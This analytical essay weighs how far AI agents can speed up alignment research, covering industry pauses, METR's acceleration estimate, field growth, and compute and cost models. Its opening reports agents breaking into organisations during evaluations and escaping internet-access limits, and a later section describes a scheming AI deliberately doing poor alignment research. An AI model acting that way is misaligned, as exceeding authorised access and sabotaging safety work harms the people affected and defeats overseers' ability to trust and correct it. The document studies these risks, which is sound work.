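Companies did pause some work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during tests. The company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training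 environments for several weeks.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to admit them too, but neither commitment required a company to slow down.

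Later that month, one of OpenAI's agents got around limits on its internet access. The company announced a wider pause that covered training, evaluating and using its most capable models with tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions show that leading companies will sometimes accept delays, even in a competitive market. But the pauses known to have ended lasted weeks and followed specific incidents. Stopping for two weeks to repair a sandbox is very different from stopping for a year because nobody knows how to align the next model.

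A pause can also stop the alignment research it is meant to make time for. An automated alignment researcher has to run code and train models, so a ban on using the most capable models with tools would stop its work unless the company made an exception. The company could switch to an older model it trusted more. A system with a high performance tax could then still be very valuable, because it might be the only one people were willing to run.

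Anthropic kept developing new models after Amodei called for a slowdown, and one of the unreleased ones finished training in September or October. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Anthropic had said only that it would bring in evaluators, so this doesn't mean it broke a promise. Its actions do suggest that a company can sincerely want the industry to slow down without wanting to slow down alone.

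### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the race between alignment and capability research as two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI systems help people build still better ones. In the safety loop, sufficiently safe AI systems help people get better at handling the next ones safely. Both loops can use the same models, but in the safety loop people must establish that a model is safe before they rely on it.

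This difference could matter a lot. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every 12 months, and making each generation safe enough for alignment research takes three months. The new system then has nine months to work on aligning its successor. If capability research doubles in speed, the next generation arrives after six months, which leaves only three months for that work. The system would have to work three times as fast to get the same amount done, even though capability research only doubled in speed. The developer could reduce this problem by shortening the three months of preparation, which is why Leike still wants a low time-to-deployment tax.

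Capability research can use a new model sooner than alignment research can. A company can have the model write training code while people are still checking whether it would be honest about alignment research. That might be reckless if the model is scheming, but its code would still often be good enough to improve the next system.

Capability research also has more of the work that agents do best, which is raising a measurable score. Alignment research is more likely to be delayed by the slow tests that worry Chen and colleagues.

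In the example above, suppose a failure appears only after a model has been in use for two months. In nine months, researchers can complete four such tests one after another, but in three months they can complete only one. They could run a hundred tests at the same time, but they couldn't use the results of one to design the next.

Problems with evaluating research can slow the capability loop too, but Carlsmith gives a reason not to rely on this. A scheming AI could deliberately do good capability research and poor alignment research. It would then speed up the capability loop while holding back the alignment loop, and its success at capability research would be weak evidence of how useful it was for alignment.

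He concludes that people should try hard to automate alignment research and should also restrain capability development. He doubts that the world will manage a long global pause. If it can only manage a short one, a lot depends on how much alignment research gets done in that time.

### How much has AI sped up Anthropic's research?

The capability loop has already started, at least in a weak form. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings could reflect those models' blind spots.

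This figure measures the share of the work AI does, not how much faster research gets. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would be only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. A larger speedup would require AI to help people with the other 74% as well.

Anthropic said in its public Risk Report in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a private version, the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

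METR examined the question independently. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees, and it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. In the summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

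The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate of that share as 80%.

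METR and Anthropic can both be roughly right, because they made different comparisons. METR compared the current pace with an earlier period, while Anthropic's Risk Report compared it with what the pace would be without AI. Suppose the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). If the pace had tripled, the same calculation would give 2.1. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the causes add up and ignores the small amount of help AI already gave in the earlier period.

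METR nevertheless criticised the August report, which it said "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted by KSL). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

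### How reliable is the estimate?

The result depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

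The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. An estimate in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Outsiders who look only at public models may therefore notice a change in pace several months late.

Infobae also describes two limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make an ordinary pace look fast.

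Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as a company's.

A large individual gain can become a much smaller overall one. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier analysis, estimated that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineers are only some of the people who do the research, and their experiments also need computing power. Better algorithms also account for only part of AI progress, perhaps 60% or 80%. If work on algorithms became 25% faster and accounted for 70% of progress, overall progress would be 17.5% faster.

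Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a higher estimate from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about the code is a large one, since an agent can easily write 300 lines where a person would have written 100.

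The biggest difficulty is that outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

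That is a sensible reason to keep the details private, but it makes it less likely that companies will share alignment research freely, as Leike hopes. A better way to learn from weak labels, for instance, could help a rival build a more capable model. Anthropic published the code and data from its weak-to-strong experiment, but companies may become less willing to publish such work as it becomes more valuable.

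Despite these doubts, the evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong. METR had access to unreleased models and confidential data, and it took no payment from Anthropic. McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions. The size of the acceleration is much less certain, and the pace may have risen by half or doubled.

### Does alignment research speed up too?

METR measured progress in capabilities, so its estimate doesn't show whether alignment research is also moving twice as fast. Some of it probably is, since agents can write code and run training experiments for alignment teams too.

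The parts of research that are hard to automate may slow alignment more than capability research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at judging which goals to pursue. Both fields need this judgement. Capability researchers who lack it can often rely on an existing benchmark, while alignment researchers may first have to work out what to measure.

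Suppose AI can instantly do 80% of the work in capability research but only 50% in alignment research, because people still have to design the tests and interpret the results. Capability research could then become five times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast. Making the alignment agents cheaper or smarter at the work they already do wouldn't close this gap, because people would still have to do the other half. Automating part of that half, or hiring more people to do it, would help more.

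For now, capability research also depends heavily on people. METR learned from Anthropic's staff that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

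thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes this easy to imagine, but AI may take over the easiest work first, and the rest could take much longer to automate.

If capability research speeds up that much, developers will be under pressure to take people out of alignment research as well. Carlsmith notes that even when people could still make the research safer, a company has to weigh that benefit against becoming less competitive. A week's delay while a person checks a result may be acceptable when a new model takes a year to develop, but it is much harder to accept when the next one is due in a month.

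An automated alignment researcher can therefore be slower and more expensive than an unrestricted capability researcher, as long as it finishes enough research, and people check enough of it, before anyone relies on a more dangerous system.

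## How does its output compare with that of a growing human team?

A company can double the number of agents it runs by renting more computers, but to double its human team it has to find and train people. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. These figures include some work outside alignment. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writes that everyone focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

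### How quickly the human field grows

The count covers 67 active organisations. Its author made an intuitive guess for each one after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with about 30 in the count. Another noticed that each update had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true current total might also be 50–100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people.

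The count also leaves out many university researchers. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to an AI classifier that used titles and abstracts. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a detectable link to a well-known safety organisation or funder.

The fitted growth rate is 21% a year, so the number of researchers doubles roughly every three and a half years. One reader estimated that capability research was growing by 30–40% a year, in which case alignment's share of all AI researchers would be shrinking. Employers want to hire faster. LinkedIn reported a 91% rise in demand for AI safety staff over the past year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. But that figure includes policy and product jobs, and vacancies add to research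 only once they are filled.

The field has plenty of applicants but too few experienced people to supervise them. An estimated 2,000–2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, several times the number of full-time researchers in the 2025 count. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Many organisations therefore hire only people who can already work independently, even when they have money to hire more people. Some interviewees added that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

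Experienced people are also expensive. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertises a salary of $350,000–500,000, and Segye Ilbo reports that OpenAI offers $380,000–500,000 plus shares for a related job. At 2,000 hours of work a year, Anthropic's range comes to $175–250 an hour.

### Why twice the people don't do twice the work

Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people already doing the work have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for a team of ten and 1,225 for a team of 50. If every pair talked for 15 minutes a week, each member of the ten-person team would spend just over two hours a week talking. Each member of the 50-person team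 would spend more than 12 hours, and members of a 160-person team would spend the whole working week.

Real teams avoid this by splitting into groups with managers, but groups that talk less are more likely to repeat one another's work. Research is especially prone to this because people usually publish what worked and not what failed, so three groups can each spend a month discovering that the same idea doesn't work.

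Research can also get harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues compared progress in several fields with the number of people working in each. The density of computer chips kept doubling at a fairly steady rate, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity across the US economy halved about every 13 years.

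Alignment may not follow the same pattern. It is a young field, and Chen and colleagues found methods that improved small models after half an hour of training, so some easy gains probably remain. Better tools can also make a researcher more productive even as the problems get harder. Still, twice as many people or agents may not produce twice as much progress.

### What copying changes

Copies of an agent avoid the training problem that Brooks described. A new copy starts with everything the model has learned and can read the project's notes in minutes. An agent that never stops also works about 8,766 hours a year, more than four times as many as a full-time employee.

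Copies can also share records of what didn't work. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents automatically recorded every negative result and every unsuccessful setting. Later agents can search these records before trying an idea, and developers can use them as training data. The team stored the important logs outside the agents' computing environments so the agents couldn't accidentally delete them.

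But agents still have to find the useful parts of a shared record. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings among agents. In the first, agents searched a database by keyword. In the second, they sent questions to a separate search system, but these questions were little better than keywords. The third, which worked best, copied all the findings into each agent's own workspace and let the agent browse them. An agent could then come across results it hadn't known to look for, as a person does when reading widely.

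Nine agents can easily keep up with a shared record of their findings. With 10,000 agents, each posting one 200-word finding an hour, the record would grow by 2 million words an hour. The agents would need summaries or would have to split into groups, and could then miss one another's work, as people do. Copying therefore greatly reduces the work of coordination but doesn't eliminate it.

### Is an agent really 37 times cheaper?

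Chen and colleagues put the cost at roughly $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for their human researchers, a ratio of about 37 to 1. The $4 pays for running the agent's own model. Neither figure includes the GPUs used to train other models in experiments, so the two can be compared as labour costs but not as the cost of a finished experiment.

Wen and colleagues put the cost of the weak-to-strong experiment at about $22 per agent-hour, including computing as well as model fees. The later figure of $4 does not show that agents became five times cheaper, because the two studies counted different costs, used different models and ran different experiments.

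The agents' cost advantage over people shrinks when computing is included, especially for experiments that need a lot of it. If an hour of research uses $18 of computing whoever does it, an agent-hour costs $22 and a human hour $168, so the ratio of human to agent cost falls from 37 to less than 8. If an experiment needs $1,000 of computing an hour, the totals are $1,004 and $1,150, and the agent saves only 13%.

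Hourly prices also don't measure how much gets done in the hour. An agent may spend part of it waiting for a training run or repeating a colleague's idea, while a person may spend it reading a paper that changes the direction of the project. A company cares more about how much it pays for each useful result. The comparisons with human proposals suggest that agents can correct a well-measured failure for much less money. There is no price per useful result for open-ended research questions, because reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

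### Ten thousand copies, or a hundred researchers?

Here is a simple way to represent duplicated effort. Suppose research output grows as the square root of the number of researchers:

output = √N

If a team's output grows as the square root of its size, four researchers produce twice as much as one, and 10,000 copies do the work of 100 researchers who never duplicate one another's work. The square root is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If output grew as team size to the power 0.75, the 10,000 copies would do the work of 1,000 such researchers.

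This discount should apply to people as well as copies, because people also duplicate work. Suppose 10,000 copies, each as good as an average human researcher and working the same hours, join the 600 people in the field. The workforce would be about 17.7 times as large, and output would be √17.7, or about 4.2, times as high. Without the copies, the field would take about 15 years to reach that size at 21% growth a year, so even with a severe discount, they would bring the equivalent of many years' growth at once.

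A larger discount may apply to copies than to people, since copies tend to have similar ideas. Suppose a problem has 200 promising approaches and each agent independently picks one at random. A hundred agents will try about 79 different approaches. Another 900 will add about 120, and the next 9,000 will add only the last one or so. Agents that favour a few approaches would cover the list more slowly. In the ten-failure study, for example, 95% of the methods for reducing power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other.

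Repeating an approach can still be useful, because agents can improve its details. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely a team explored and how well it did. Scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed level or fell slightly. A thousand similar agents may therefore be more useful on well-studied problems than the example suggests, but they may be much less useful on a problem where the usual approach fails.

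### When there aren't enough computers

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the amount of computing, with both set to 1 today. Suppose output is

output = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

With labour (L) and computing (K) both at 1, output is 1. If labour increases a hundredfold and computing stays the same, output is 1 / (0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. Adding more agents can never raise it above 2, because they all wait for the same computers. If computing also increases tenfold, output rises to about 18.

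This formula makes labour a poor substitute for computing. Economists measure how well one can replace the other by the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. If σ is 0.5, as it is here, then when labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down uses only 0.5% more labour per unit of computing. The general version of the formula is

output = (0.5Lʳ + 0.5Kʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

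When σ is exactly 1, this becomes √(L × K). The table shows what happens to output when only labour increases.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

So whether 10,000 times as much labour doubles output or multiplies it by thousands depends on how easily labour can replace computing, which nobody knows well. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could replace computing very easily. But the largest models keep growing, so an experiment at that scale needs more computing each year. When they allowed for this, labour and computing were complements, meaning that more of one is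 of limited use without more of the other. Four companies over eleven years is very little data, and it covers AI research as a whole, so it can't settle the question for alignment.

Extra labour helps a lot if alignment researchers can learn what they need from small models. But methods found on small models may not work on large ones, and Wen and colleagues add that some methods might work only on large ones. Training a model of 400 billion parameters would take about a hundred times as much computing as training the weak-to-strong experiment's 4-billion-parameter student on the same data. A team that had to test every idea at that size could run about a hundredth as many tests with the same amount of computing.

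Better researchers can also get more out of the same computers. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the human experts' scores with less than half the GPU time, so good experimental design can replace some computing. This is a reason to make agents more skilful, but not necessarily to run more of them, because a thousand copies that design equally wasteful experiments will wait longer for GPUs.

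Unlike human researchers, agents run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments, so they also add to the demand for computing. A company with a fixed number of chips therefore has to decide how many to use for agents to come up with ideas and how many for testing those ideas.

### Could agents do a million years of research?

Predictions about automated research often use researcher-years as the unit. Leike, for example, hopes for thousands of them every week. Cirstea (2023), in *How promising is automating alignment research?*, says that success could bring the equivalent of "millions of person-years of alignment research" within a couple of months.

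A thousand years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, is 2 million hours. About 12,000 agents running day and night could do that in a week, which would cost $8 million at $4 per agent-hour or $44 million at $22. A large AI company could afford this, at least for a few weeks.

Doing a million years' work in two months is much harder. It would take about 1.4 million agents running without a break and cost $8 billion in model fees, or $44 billion at the weak-to-strong price. If each agent had one GPU for its experiments, the company would need 1.4 million GPUs, plus the chips that ran the agents.

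These figures measure effort and assume that an agent-hour is as productive as a human hour. The two models above give rough estimates of the resulting progress. A million working years in two months is the effort of 6 million full-time researchers, or 10,000 times the present field. Under the square-root rule, output would be 100 times as high, so two months would bring about as much progress as the present field would make in 17 years. If computing is the limit and σ is 0.5, the same two months would bring only as much progress as the present field would make in about four months.

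Some research also has to happen in order. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Their own experiment used 800 agent-hours, or about 89 hours for each of the nine agents. If a training run takes two hours, an agent has time for about 44 runs in a row and can learn from each before planning the next. If 800 agents had worked for one hour each instead, the total effort would have been the same, but none of them would have seen the result of even one two-hour run.

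Faster experiments would help. So would running many possible next steps at once in case one is needed, but that takes a lot of extra computing power.

### Who reads it all?

Suppose each year of automated research produces two papers, and a person needs five hours to check each one. A thousand years' work would produce 2,000 papers, which would take 10,000 hours to check. If the agents did that much work every week, 600 people working 40-hour weeks would have to spend about 40% of their time checking it. A million years' work would take the same 600 people more than eight years to check, even if they did nothing else.

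People would not read everything, because reading can cost far more than running the agents. In the ten-failure study, a team of five agents working for the full 48 hours cost at most $960 in model fees. If a researcher paid $150 an hour had spent an hour on each of 150 mini-papers, the reading would have cost $22,500. Reading only the five with the highest scores would have cost $750. That is sensible if the score is a good guide to quality, but otherwise the reader may miss the best idea, as well as the agents' mistakes in the unread papers.

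The methods also get harder to read as a run goes on. Chen and colleagues had Claude rate the complexity of each method, and found that the agents' methods became more complex over time on all ten failures. Scores rose too, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker, or even reversed. This suggests that people could sometimes choose a simpler method from near the top of the leaderboard and give up very little of the score.

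Wen and colleagues expect that if training rewards agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify. Science would then be less about understanding and more about raising a score. They suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow. If that halved the time needed to check a paper, the same reviewers could check twice as many, which may help more than doubling the number of agents.

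### More code than finished software

Programmers have used AI on a large scale for longer than alignment researchers have, so their experience gives some idea of how much extra activity becomes finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

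One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. If coding used to take about 36% of the time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, total output rises by 30%. The rest of the time might go to deciding what to build, testing it and fixing problems that users report. The causes could be different, since the 180% is the top of a range and some of the extra code may have been of little use.

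The comparison holds fairly well for a research team that uses AI mainly to write code, because someone still has to choose the question and work out what the results mean. That is also a good reason not to treat the growth in code at Anthropic, which Kwa used in his estimate, as growth in research.

It holds less well for the agents in Anthropic's two alignment experiments, because they did much more than write code. They also needed only one good result, so a team that tries 150 methods and uses only the best may still have done very well.

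Downloads are an even looser comparison. New software has to compete for users' attention, but an alignment method could be very valuable even if only three or four companies adopted it. Those companies would still have to make it work in their own systems. Wen and colleagues note that a method for production also has to run efficiently on the available hardware and fit the existing software, which a single score doesn't capture.

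### Which work is left for people?

The hiring managers who spoke to MATS Research expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. At the time, organisations most wanted what MATS calls "Iterators", people who quickly run experiments within an established line of research. Most technical organisations expected "Connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the everyday experimental work. They also wanted more "Amplifiers", who manage projects and help other people's research succeed.

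These are predictions from a small set of interviews, and MATS has not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was. The predictions do fit the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents handled the engineering but gave up on reasonable ideas after weak tests. People who can tell a weak test from a strong one should become more valuable as agents do more of the engineering.

Experience also affects how much people gain from AI. The interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and correct it, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it. A senior researcher with ten agents may therefore achieve much more than a junior researcher with ten.

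Today's senior researchers learned to judge experiments partly by running a lot of them. If organisations give that work to agents and hire fewer juniors, they may save money now but have too few people able to supervise agents in ten years. They could still hire juniors and have them rerun some of the agents' experiments to look for mistakes. That would be slower than letting the agents work alone, but it would train new reviewers and check some of the research.

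Some jobs inside companies will probably also change slowly. A team that makes a commercial model more honest has to avoid making it worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS Research, people can't learn this work outside the leading companies, and it usually requires years of engineering experience. Agents may do more of it as they improve, but they will need access to the same internal systems.

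Wen and colleagues describe a division of labour that doesn't require agents to have good taste. Researchers often want to know how well an idea would do with a certain amount of GPU time, or which details of a method matter most. Answering such questions used to take so much human effort that people had to guess. Agents could now run the experiments, and people could use the results to decide which projects to pursue. That would give people more time for vaguer and riskier projects, where Wen and colleagues think human judgement is needed most.

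The number of agents to buy then depends on how many questions people can ask well. A team with $1.2 million a year to spend, not counting its own computing, can employ four researchers at $150 an hour. If it employs three, the remaining $300,000 pays for about 17 projects the size of the weak-to-strong run, and the researchers have roughly nine weeks of working time for each project. With two researchers, it can afford 33 projects, at about three weeks each. With one, it can afford 50, at about a week each.

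A week might be enough to set up and check a project that uses existing benchmarks, but would rarely be enough if people first had to work out what to measure. A team that works mostly on such problems would probably do better to keep its fourth researcher.
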